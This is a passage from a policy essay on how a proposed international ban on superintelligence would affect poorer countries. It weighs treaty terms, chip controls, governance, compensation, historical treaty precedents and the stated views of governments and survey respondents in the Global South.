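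People in a poorer state that depended on gifts of money would lose some control over their government's decisions, even if the money came every year. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people are unfree when someone else has the power to interfere with them at will, even if that person is kind and never does. A government that could not replace the gift would have good reason to avoid offending the giver. Without being threatened, it might change its vote at the UN, hand over farmers' land for a mine or drop a complaint about a harmful medicine. Its citizens might have no say in which illnesses doctors treated first, even if their health care was excellent.

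Someone who cares only about how well people's lives go could deny that dependence is a loss if the help never stops and the giver always chooses well. A mother whose child needs a vaccine would be right to value it above her government's independence. Extremely poor people now have little power over their own governments or foreign donors, so they have less independence to lose than a middle-class Kenyan. Dependence alone is therefore a weak reason to deny them a large and reliable improvement in their lives.

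Reliability is the harder condition to meet. If there were a 5 per cent chance each year that the great power would end the gift for good, there would be a 64 per cent chance of it ending within 20 years (1 − 0.95²⁰). By then the poorer state might have no export industry to return to. Abungu and colleagues urge poorer countries to form coalitions and press AI companies and Western governments while the technology is still under development. These countries could use what leverage they have to obtain binding promises, but they would need a way to enforce them after the leverage had gone.

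## How the terms of a ban change its effect on poorer countries

Poorer countries could use their remaining leverage to improve the terms of a ban, as well as to support or oppose one. Suppose two treaties prohibit training AI above the same limit. Under the first, every country that signs may buy chips to run permitted AI, and the leading powers pay for vaccines and clinics in poorer countries. Under the second, the leading powers keep the chips and pay nothing. Both treaties would give a farmer in Malawi the same protection from superintelligence and deny her the same benefits of it, but only the first would give her anything in return.

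### Limits on training and research

The draft treaty from Scher and colleagues would cap training at 10²⁴ FLOP. The cap would have little effect on most poorer countries, because few of their researchers train models that large. These researchers have more reason to adapt existing models. For example, a team in Kano might train an open model on Hausa text so that nurses could consult it in their own language. The draft would require approval to use more than 10²² FLOP to adapt a model that predates the treaty, and would prohibit using more than 10²³.

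By a standard approximation, training takes 6 FLOP per parameter in use per token, or word fragment, of text. DeepSeek-R1 uses about 37 billion parameters at a time, so the team could train it on 10²²/(6 × 37 × 10⁹), or about 45 billion tokens, without asking anyone's permission. That is far more Hausa text than exists online.

A larger project would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The treaty's technical body could also exempt medical technology and other uses it judged safe, even above the main cap, unless the United States or China vetoed the exemption. A laboratory could therefore seek permission to train a large model to find malaria drugs, though its own government would have no vote.

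The research restrictions could hurt poorer countries more. The draft treaty encourages research on specific applications, such as drug discovery and diagnosis. But it would restrict work that greatly reduces the computing power needed to train general AI, and that work is most useful to researchers with few chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that costs $1 million to train today would cost about $4,000 in five years, which a university in Dhaka might afford. The treaty can't simply exempt that university, because the same progress would eventually let someone build a dangerous system on unmonitored computers.

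The draft would also restrict the design of more efficient chips, which would keep some permitted AI expensive. If a tool for difficult diagnoses costs $10 a patient now and better chips would cut that by 30 per cent a year, it would cost 28 cents after ten years without the restriction. Companies could offset part of this loss by using their training chips to run existing models instead.

### Chips for members and non-members

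Governments that joined the treaty would have 120 days to bring every large group of chips into monitored facilities. A group counts as large if it has more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The United States and China would have to do most of this work because they control most of the computing power. Owners elsewhere could keep their chips and use them remotely. A hospital in Accra that already rents computing power from abroad would notice little change.

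Whether a country joined the ban would matter more. Members could usually buy AI chips from each other, but would normally have to refuse to sell them to non-members. Non-members could still rent computing power in member countries, though Scher and colleagues suggest that members could ban this too, along with access to AI models. A poor country that stayed out might then lose access to the permitted AI its clinics used, even if it didn't want to build superintelligence.

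Even members would need American and Chinese consent to buy chip-making equipment. The two countries could also limit the world's annual production of AI chips. India, which wants its own chip industry, would have more to lose from these rules than Chad.

American law could restrict access without any treaty. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the pause in Sanders and Casar's bill would cover systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, a threshold ten times the treaty's cap. Sanders and Casar also want to prevent superintelligence "anywhere in the world" through international agreements, work with allies and policies such as export controls, but they don't specify which exports.

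Such controls could be far-reaching. An earlier Sanders bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), introduced in the U.S. Senate in March, would stop exports of computing hardware for AI data centres, or for training or running models at scale, to countries without comparable AI laws. Those laws would have to require, among other things, government review of AI products before release, policies to prevent job losses, and union jobs at data centres. Few low-income countries could pass and enforce all of this. The bill would also require AI companies to share their wealth, but only with "the people of the United States".

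Controls on hardware for training superintelligence would barely affect poor people, but extending those controls to the computers that run existing models could deprive poor people of AI that remained legal in America.

### Who decides and who enforces

An Executive Council would govern the treaty, with the United States and China as its first members. They could admit others, and Scher and colleagues expect them to choose states with significant power or leverage over AI. Council members would fund the regular budget, so a country outside the council, such as Malawi, would owe no dues. It would also have no vote on amendments, which would bind every treaty member as soon as the council agreed to them.

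Scher and colleagues want few decision-makers so that the treaty can adapt quickly. A government that can't build superintelligence may not need a vote on how to inspect Chinese data centres. But the treaty's council would also decide which medical projects to exempt, how many chips to make and when to end the ban, and poor people have a large stake in all three.

A member could leave with a year's notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large groups of chips. Anyone who broke the limits, inside or outside the treaty, could face sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes. Any member could act on "credible evidence", and the others would promise not to retaliate. The attacker would have to limit civilian harm only "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". The council would review each attack afterwards, but its decisions need consensus, so it could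 not condemn an American strike unless the United States agreed.

In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that no government that understood the danger would want to build superintelligence. If a government persisted anyway, they would accept limited military action against it, or even war if that government escalated.

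Poor countries are unlikely targets of enforcement because they have few chips. But a foreign company that wanted to evade the ban might choose a country with cheap electricity and few inspectors. The draft would treat any unauthorised development above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so even a company making a translation tool could expose its host country to sanctions. Broad sanctions often hurt people who had no part in the offence, as they did in Iraq in the 1990s.

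Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse the treaty's controls. Each member would need an agency to keep in touch with AI researchers and punish forbidden work, which would give an autocrat an excuse to harass academics who criticize the government. Scher and colleagues reply that superintelligence could give far more power to between one and ten people. That is a good reason to accept some risk of abuse, but the treaty could reduce the risk by letting researchers appeal to a court outside their own country.

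### Whether a ban would freeze the hierarchy

A ban would not necessarily make poor countries worse off, even if it kept today's leading countries on top, as opponents can argue it would. The table shows the result of different growth rates over 20 years, starting with a rich country whose income is 40 times a poor country's.

| Scenario | Yearly growth, poor and rich | Poor country's income (now 1) | Rich country's income (now 40) | Ratio |
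|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | 4% and 3% | 2.2 | 72 | 33 |
| Superintelligence, gains not shared | 4% and 10% | 2.2 | 269 | 123 |
| Superintelligence, gains partly shared | 6% and 10% | 3.2 | 269 | 84 |

If the gains from superintelligence would not reach the poor country, the country loses nothing from the ban, which prevents a much wider gap between it and richer countries. If some of the gains would reach it, the ban leaves it with a smaller gap but about a third less income than it would otherwise have. A prioritarian should care more about the lost income than about the gap.

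The charge is stronger when applied to the technology itself. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models trained above their main cap by mid-2025, all of which could stay in use. American and Chinese companies would therefore own systems that Indian or Brazilian companies could not lawfully match without an exemption, and the draft would not require the owners to share them. A treaty could reduce this advantage by requiring owners to license these older models to every member country at cost.

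The poorest countries would lose less from such a freeze, since they were unlikely to build leading models anyway. Without a ban, the first country to build superintelligence might gain a permanent lead. The hierarchy is therefore a reason to oppose a ban mainly if other countries would otherwise have time to catch up.

### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, is a precedent for banning a dangerous technology while promising its benefits to everyone. The five states that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 could keep them, but had to pursue disarmament talks in good faith. Other members gave up the right to acquire them. In return, the treaty recognised an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and committed members to exchange equipment and knowledge, with consideration for the needs of developing areas.

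Members have partly kept this promise. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) helps about 150 countries use nuclear science in medicine and farming. In the 1990s, for example, scientists released sterilised male tsetse flies on Zanzibar's main island to wipe out the tsetse flies there, which had spread disease among cattle, and they succeeded. But the agency's main fund for such work depends on voluntary payments and receives only around €90 million a year, or about €600,000 per country. When the agency launched a cancer programme in 2022, more than 20 African countries had no radiotherapy.

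Fifty years after the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect, Africa's only nuclear power station was in South Africa. High costs and small electricity grids explain this better than broken promises to share civilian nuclear technology. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 to about 12,000, but the five states the treaty recognises as nuclear powers all still have nuclear weapons. India never signed, yet its size and strategic value helped it win an exemption in 2008 to buy foreign reactors and fuel, which was more than many poorer states gained from membership.

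The draft AI treaty is fairer than the Non-Proliferation Treaty in that the United States and China would have to obey the same training limits as everyone else, but it is less fair in how members make decisions. Scher and colleagues model their council on the IAEA's board, but that board has 35 members from every region.

The draft also promises less. Its preamble refers to preserving access to AI's benefits, and an early stage of the plan would pool resources so that countries could benefit without their own AI programmes, but no article requires anyone to supply a particular service or sum. A firm promise might still achieve more for AI than it did for nuclear power, because serving one more clinic with an existing model costs far less than building a reactor.

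### Who can end a ban

The draft treaty has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting its restrictions once researchers have been solving alignment problems, or problems in making AI pursue the goals people intend, for years. They would also want strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored development project. World leaders could add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. They could therefore also require a plan to deliver the benefits to poor people.

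Like the windfall clause, such a plan would need to come before anyone built superintelligence. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that the United States and China could each promise to share the benefits if it won the race, because each would value a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's power and resources more than a 20 per cent chance of all of them. Neither country has this reason to include Malawi, which has no chance of winning. Malawi's best opportunity to secure a share would come while the two countries still wanted its signature on a ban.

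The Statement on Superintelligence would instead make lifting the ban depend on scientific consensus and public support. Scientists from rich and poor countries can agree on how dangerous a system is and still disagree about whether it is safe enough. In Bostrom's model, for instance, people who would receive few of the benefits should wait for a much lower risk than people who would receive all of them.

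If lifting a ban requires public support, the outcome may depend on which countries' people are counted. Suppose that 40 per cent of people in high-income countries and 70 per cent elsewhere wanted to lift the ban. Since high-income countries have about 17 per cent of the world's people, 65 per cent of humanity would be in favour, but polls in high-income countries would show a majority against. If the two percentages were reversed, high-income countries could lift a ban that most of humanity wanted to keep.

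Giving poorer countries a veto would protect them from a launch they opposed but could also prolong a ban they wanted to end. Suppose a council votes on lifting the ban every three years, and each member has an independent 80 per cent chance of agreeing each time. Unanimous agreement would take about five years on average with two members (3/0.8²) and about nine with five (3/0.8⁵).

The next table uses Bostrom's model to show how much harm a long extension could do. As before, people have 40 years left to live without superintelligence, and the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year.

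| Length of ban | Life expectancy if success would give 60 years | Life expectancy if success would give 1,400 years |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 49.9 years | 810 years |
| 40 years | 47.2 years | 540 years |
| 60 years | 44.5 years | 340 years |
| Permanent | 40 years | 40 years |

Extending the ban from 20 years to 40 would lower people's life expectancy by 2.7 years if they would receive few of the benefits of superintelligence, and by about 277 years if they would receive all of them. An indefinite ban would therefore do poor people the most harm if they would have received all of the benefits.

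### Actual and possible compensation

Rich countries could make up for some of this loss with money. In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed judging a policy by whether the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. This test requires only that compensation be possible, not that the winners actually pay it. If a ban were worth $100 billion a year to rich people and cost poor people $10 billion, it would pass even if the poor received nothing.

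The economist Amartya Sen objected that possible compensation is no comfort to losers who are already among the worst off. His objection applies to both sides of this debate. Supporters of a ban can't excuse poor people's losses by pointing out that rich countries could buy more bed nets, and opponents can't count wealth as a benefit to the poor if the owners of superintelligence could share it but would keep it.

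Even if compensation is paid, it could make up for the harm to poor people as a group and still miss some of those who lost. A fund that prevents malaria, for example, would help a child in Niger but not her grandmother, who might have lived longer with a new treatment for dementia.

### What $10 billion a year could do

GiveWell, an American charity evaluator, has in recent years estimated that its top charities save a life for roughly $3,000 to $5,500. Most of the people saved are young children, protected by malaria drugs, bed nets, vitamin A and vaccination. The estimates are uncertain, partly because nobody can observe which children would have died without help.

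The table assumes that the cost of saving a life rises as spending grows. At a constant $5,000 a life, $10 billion a year would save two million people a year, which is too optimistic. Two million is about 40 per cent of all annual deaths among children under five, and malaria, the target of much of GiveWell's spending, kills only about 600,000 people a year. GiveWell directs roughly $400 million a year, so a fund 25 times as large would soon run out of the cheapest ways to save lives.

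| Part of the fund | Assumed cost of saving a life | Lives saved each year |
|---|---|---|
| First $1 billion | $5,000 | 200,000 |
| Next $3 billion | $10,000 | 300,000 |
| Last $6 billion | $20,000 | 300,000 |
| Whole fund | $12,500 on average | 800,000 |

If each of these 800,000 people gained 60 years, the fund would add 48 million years of life annually, or 960 million over 20 years. If a ban were extended from 20 years to 40, the 824 million people in extreme poverty would lose about 2.2 billion years of life, assuming success would have given them only 60 years each. The fund would make up for a little over 40 per cent of that loss. If success would have given them 1,400 years each, the fund would make up for less than half of one per cent.

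Aid could therefore make up for much of what poor people lose only if superintelligence would have done little for them. For the first 20 years, people in the 60-year case would need no compensation on average, because in the model the wait itself makes them better off.

### Whether anyone would pay

Ten billion dollars a year is about a sixtieth of one per cent of world consumption, and about 2.5 per cent of the roughly $400 billion that the largest technology companies invested in 2025, much of it in AI data centres. A ban would free some of that $400 billion, but the money would belong to the companies and their shareholders, so governments would have to tax it to spend it.

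Recent decisions about aid suggest that they would be reluctant to spend it abroad. The United States dismantled its main aid agency in 2025, and Britain decided to cut aid from 0.5 to 0.3 per cent of national income by 2027. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development expected official aid to fall by 9 to 17 per cent in 2025, from about $212 billion in 2024. That is a loss of $19 billion to $36 billion a year, two to almost four times the size of the fund.

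Daniella Cavalcanti and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet* in 2025 that the American cuts alone could cause more than 14 million additional deaths by 2030. Under the assumptions in the table, the fund would save four million people in five years. The fund might not add to existing aid, since a government could pay into it and cut its other aid programmes by the same amount.

Neither the draft treaty nor Sanders and Casar's summary includes compensation for poorer countries. President Trump, whose government made the largest aid cuts, told the United Nations in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Roll Call. He would probably like a treaty even less if it also sent American money abroad.

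The best precedent for compensation is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out ozone-destroying chemicals. Its rich members gave poorer countries extra time to comply and have paid more than $4 billion to help them do it. They agreed to set up a fund for this in 1990, after China and India had made clear they would not join without financial help. Those two countries could have undermined the treaty by making the chemicals themselves. India might have similar leverage over a ban on superintelligence, and so might a country with cheap electricity where companies could hide data centres. Chad and Malawi would have much less, so they would probably have to rely on larger countries to bargain for them.

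## What people and governments in poorer countries say they want

A larger country bargaining for Chad and Malawi would need to know what people there wanted, and nobody has asked them about superintelligence. Governments have said a good deal about AI in general, and pollsters have questioned tens of thousands of people outside rich countries. Both sides of the debate over a ban can find support in these speeches and polls, but often only by overstating what people said.

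### Why ask

A farmer would have a claim to be heard even if economists could calculate her interests perfectly, because she would bear part of the risk of a launch and part of the loss from a ban. In practice, asking her would also improve their calculation, because her break-even risk depends on how much she values a longer old age or her village's survival, and she knows that better than they do.

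Outsiders often guess wrongly what poor people think. For a 2015 report, the World Bank asked its staff to predict poor people's answers to a survey. The staff expected 42 per cent of poor people in Nairobi to agree that vaccines are risky because they can cause sterilisation, but only 11 per cent did. The staff also expected poor people to feel much more helpless about the future than they said they did. Someone in London or San Francisco who assumes that a Kenyan labourer would accept or refuse a large risk for a higher income is making the same kind of guess.

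### What governments asked for in 2026

India hosted an international AI summit in February 2026. According to The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026), earlier summits in Britain, South Korea and France had put significant emphasis on the dangers of the most advanced models, and India shifted attention to economic development. The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) sets out voluntary initiatives on affordable access, skills and energy efficiency, and does not mention a pause or superintelligence. The 87 countries that endorsed it include Bangladesh, Ethiopia and Mozambique, but also the United States and China. The American government is unlikely to have endorsed a text that proposed a pause, so the omission is weak evidence of what countries like Ethiopia want.

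In July, delegations from 163 countries met in Geneva for the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* (2026). Uruguay spoke there for China and the Group of 77, a coalition of more than 130 developing countries. It called AI "first and foremost, a development issue" and asked for training, money, technology and "policy space" (freedom to set national rules). It endorsed human oversight but proposed no limit on what companies may build (Group of 77, 2026). The South Centre, a research organisation that developing countries set up, made similar points in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) and added that "a handful of large economies" could not decide the rules alone.

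By September the debate had moved closer to a ban. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had called on developers to "pace the frontier", or slow down until safety work catches up, and the heads of several rival companies had backed the idea (Stokel-Walker, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, 2026). At that month's UN meetings, 128 delegations mentioned AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier, according to a Reuters report in Dunya News, *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026). The table draws on Jahangir and Hendrix's *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (2026) and, for Brazil, Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026).

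| Speaker, September 2026 | Main request | On slowing or limiting AI |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil, President Lula, 22 September | Regulation of AI and large technology companies | Criticised "a race with no ethical boundaries" |
| Pakistan, Foreign Minister Dar, 23 September | No control of access by a few countries or companies | Took calls for pacing seriously, but "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping" |
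| DR Congo, Prime Minister Suminwa, 23 September | A fund to build AI skills and capacity | No stated position |
| Nigeria, Vice President Shettima, 24 September | AI for health, schools, farming and government | "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia" |
| Bangladesh, Prime Minister Rahman, 24 September | Technology transfer and affordable access | No stated position |
| India, External Affairs Minister Jaishankar, September | Each nation's right to develop its own models | No stated position |

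None of these speakers asked for a ban on superintelligence or rejected one by name. The African Union has not taken a position on a ban either. Its Continental AI Strategy, which ministers endorsed in July 2024, is mainly about using AI for development.

Their remarks do suggest which bans they would resist. India's claim to develop its own models conflicts with the training cap in the draft treaty from Scher and colleagues. Pakistan could reasonably call that treaty gatekeeping, because the United States and China would decide who gets exemptions and how many chips the world makes. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, told the General Assembly that AI must be "governed by rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". A council of a few powerful states would not meet that requirement.

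The fear of being left behind could also lead a government to favour a slowdown. Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian diplomat who co-chaired the Geneva meeting, said developing countries worry that AI is advancing too fast for them ever to catch up, according to Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (2026). A pause that stopped only the leading companies would give these countries time to catch up. A ban that set the same limit for everyone would not let them catch up in building the largest models, though they could still catch up in using models that remained legal.

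### The call that Kenya and South Africa signed

On 21 September, Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (Office of the President of Finland, 2026). Its 22 signatories include Kenya's president, William Ruto, and South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa. They want companies to test models before release and let independent experts evaluate them, and governments to agree on common standards and report serious incidents to each other. They also ask UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, make verification possible and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. They want all this done "without widening the gap" between countries in access to AI's benefits.

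The signatories do not ask for a ban, and a company that passed the tests could go on to build superintelligence. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, welcomed that week's appeals from world leaders but asked for more in his *Statement* (2026), including a halt to work on AI that improves itself. The institution the signatories have in mind could one day enforce a ban, since a ban would also need verification and agreed thresholds, but a government can support inspections without supporting a ban.

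The call also provides little evidence about what poorer countries want. The signatories at its launch lead or represent 20 countries and the European Commission. The World Bank classes none of the 20 as low-income and only Kenya as lower-middle-income. South Africa has many very poor citizens, but it is an upper-middle-income country.

### An argument for worrying more

Some researchers think these governments are paying too little attention to the most powerful systems. They warn of manipulation, cultural domination and mass death, in addition to the lost jobs, deadlier wars and stronger autocrats that Abungu and colleagues expect in poorer countries.

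Abungu and colleagues worry about culture because of how companies train models. Most training text comes from a few parts of the world, and the people who rate a model's answers bring their own values. One study they cite found that OpenAI's models gave far more secular answers after this kind of training. They doubt that further training on local text would change such values much. A Hausa-speaking nurse could then have a model that is fluent in her language but gives advice about family or religion that her patients find alien.

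The danger of mass death comes from AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Abungu and colleagues think such deaths would be especially unjust in countries that neither built the technology nor received most of its benefits. They add that extinction would violate the duty to future generations that many communities in these countries recognise.

The researchers think national rules would offer little protection. People can get around a block on a foreign AI service with software that hides their location, and the service may run on computers in another country. When the paper appeared, the researchers knew of no regulator in the Global South that had investigated the use of AI at home. So they want governments to act while companies are still developing the technology, for example by appointing experts on the most capable systems.

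A ban would fit this diagnosis because it would restrict development itself, but Abungu and colleagues do not propose one. Mandatory testing before release, as in the September call, would also intervene early. The argument by Abungu and colleagues gives poorer countries a reason to demand some control over development, but leaves open how strict that control should be.

### What surveys have found

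Surveys tend to find more optimism about AI in poorer countries than in rich ones. The British firm Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, and GZERO Media (2026) reported the results in June. Nigerians were the most likely to expect AI to improve society, on balance, followed by people in Vietnam, India and Brazil. Americans and Canadians were the most pessimistic. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, from a survey of about 48,000 people in 47 countries, reports that half of people in emerging economies think the benefits outweigh the risks. Across all 47 countries, 70 per cent think AI needs regulation.

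People often feel both hope and fear about AI. Among people under 35 in the 32 countries that Ipsos (2026) surveyed, an average of 56 per cent said AI made them excited and 52 per cent said it made them nervous, so some must have felt both. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of Indians who were nervous rose by 14 percentage points, the largest rise in any country surveyed, while the share who were excited rose by two points, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). That comparison uses Ipsos polls, and the later poll covered 23,216 adults in 30 countries.

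For *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lundgren and Tallberg asked 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025 to choose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing and in war. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, gave control to governments or companies, and applied nationally or internationally. People chose proposals that put safety first about 56 per cent of the time and those that put innovation first about 44 per cent. The preference for safety was somewhat weaker in Brazil and South Africa than in Britain, Germany and the United States, and weaker still in India. People in all three developing countries preferred international rules to national ones.

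Respondents with high incomes, advanced education and professional jobs favoured safety less strongly than other respondents. The diplomats and ministers who speak for poorer countries belong to this more privileged group, so they may understate their citizens' caution. But people with lower incomes and less education were less likely to agree that AI needs regulation, so the survey does not show that the poor want stricter rules.

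These samples include few very poor people. Lundgren and Tallberg used an online panel, and Ipsos usually warns that its respondents in countries such as South Africa are more urban, educated and affluent than the general population. Suppose 40 per cent of a country's adults are online and 80 per cent of them say they welcome AI. If nobody asks the offline adults, the national figure could be anywhere from 32 to 92 per cent.

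Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) has better samples. Pew surveyed 28,333 adults in 24 countries outside the United States in early 2025, with face-to-face interviews in India, Kenya and Nigeria. In India 19 per cent were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 48 per cent in Brazil, according to a summary by New Space Economy (2026). But Futurism's *Désabusé et Méfiant* reports that only 14 per cent of Indians and 12 per cent of Kenyans in the same survey had heard "a lot" about AI, which means many of the others were giving an opinion on something they knew little about.

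The surveys by Pew, Public First, and Lundgren and Tallberg included no low-income countries. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of the research, found that the vast majority of studies cover high-income countries.

No survey has asked a representative sample of the global poor whether they want superintelligence or a ban on it. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults that let respondents distinguish between regulating superhuman AI and never building it. Until pollsters ask a similar question in countries such as Niger or Malawi, no one can measure whether the public support that the Statement on Superintelligence requires exists among the global poor.

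### Whether liking AI means opposing a ban

Optimism about AI in Nigeria and India does not necessarily mean that people there would vote against a ban on superintelligence. Most respondents were thinking of AI they had used or heard about, and much of that would remain lawful under a narrow ban. A farmer in Odisha can be grateful for a monsoon forecast and still oppose building a machine that might kill her children. Public First found that many respondents feared AI "taking control", even though overall optimism varied greatly between countries.

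Governments' stated hopes also depend largely on AI that a ban would still allow. The Group of 77 spoke of better public services, schools, health systems and harvests. Current models and specialised tools can help with all of these, though superintelligence might help far more. According to Dunya News, the International Monetary Fund has estimated that AI could make sub-Saharan Africa's economy about 4 per cent larger over a decade. A gain of that size does not require superintelligence.

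Optimism about AI is better evidence against a broad ban than against a ban on superintelligence alone. If a law removed the best existing models from clinics and phones, people who valued those models would have reason to object. People who expect AI to make their country rich might also want systems more capable than today's, which would fit the weaker preference for safety in India. But nobody has asked them to weigh a large further gain against a risk of extinction.

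Supporters of a ban can make the opposite mistake of assuming that the 70 per cent who want regulation also want a ban. That group includes people who want rules on privacy, fake videos or hiring, and they may not want to ban superintelligence.

Abungu and colleagues suspect that high trust in AI makes people easier to manipulate, and they cite research in which Brazilians trusted AI much more than they understood it. That is a reason to give people better information before asking their views, but optimistic answers still deserve attention, since Americans who fear AI may not understand it well either.

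### Whether a president can consent for the poor

A president's signature is better evidence of what his government is willing to support than of what the country's poorest people want. Ruto won 50.5 per cent of the vote in Kenya's 2022 election on a turnout of about 65 per cent, so about a third of registered voters chose him, and the campaign was not about AI. Kenyans also do not always accept the measures he supports. In June 2024 he withdrew a tax bill that he had championed, after protesters stormed parliament and police killed dozens of people.

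When Shettima rejected "paranoia" on Nigeria's behalf, he was delivering a statement by President Bola Tinubu. Tinubu won about 37 per cent of the vote in 2023 on a turnout of about 27 per cent, so roughly one registered voter in ten chose him. If Ruto's signature does not show that poor Kenyans want more control over AI, Tinubu's statement does not show that poor Nigerians accept the risk of having less control.

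Governments often sign treaties without polling their poorest citizens, and it would be odd to require a poll only for treaties on AI. An elected government has some authority to decide for its people, especially if parliament debates the treaty and voters can remove those who signed it. This authority is more convincing when a later government can reverse the decision. Voters could press their government to leave a ban, though that would not bring back people who had died waiting for the benefits of superintelligence. A launch that killed everyone could not be reversed, because no voters or government would remain.

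In July 2026 two campaign coalitions, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, said that AI innovation had "consolidated the neocolonial structures of development", in a joint statement published by the African internet policy group CIPESA (2026). Their language was much harsher than the Group of 77's that month. Campaign groups can express grievances that ministers leave out, but poor people did not elect them either.

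Organisers could ask poor people directly by convening an assembly chosen by lot. In 2021 the Global Assembly brought together 100 people from around the world, mostly online, to discuss climate change. If organisers drew 1,000 people at random from the world's population to discuss superintelligence, about 450 would live on less than $8.30 a day, including about 100 in extreme poverty. Participants would need interpreters, pay for lost work, and time to question both supporters and opponents of a ban. Whoever wrote the briefing could still sway them, and they could not consent on behalf of everyone else. But their answers would be the first direct evidence of what informed poor people think about a ban.
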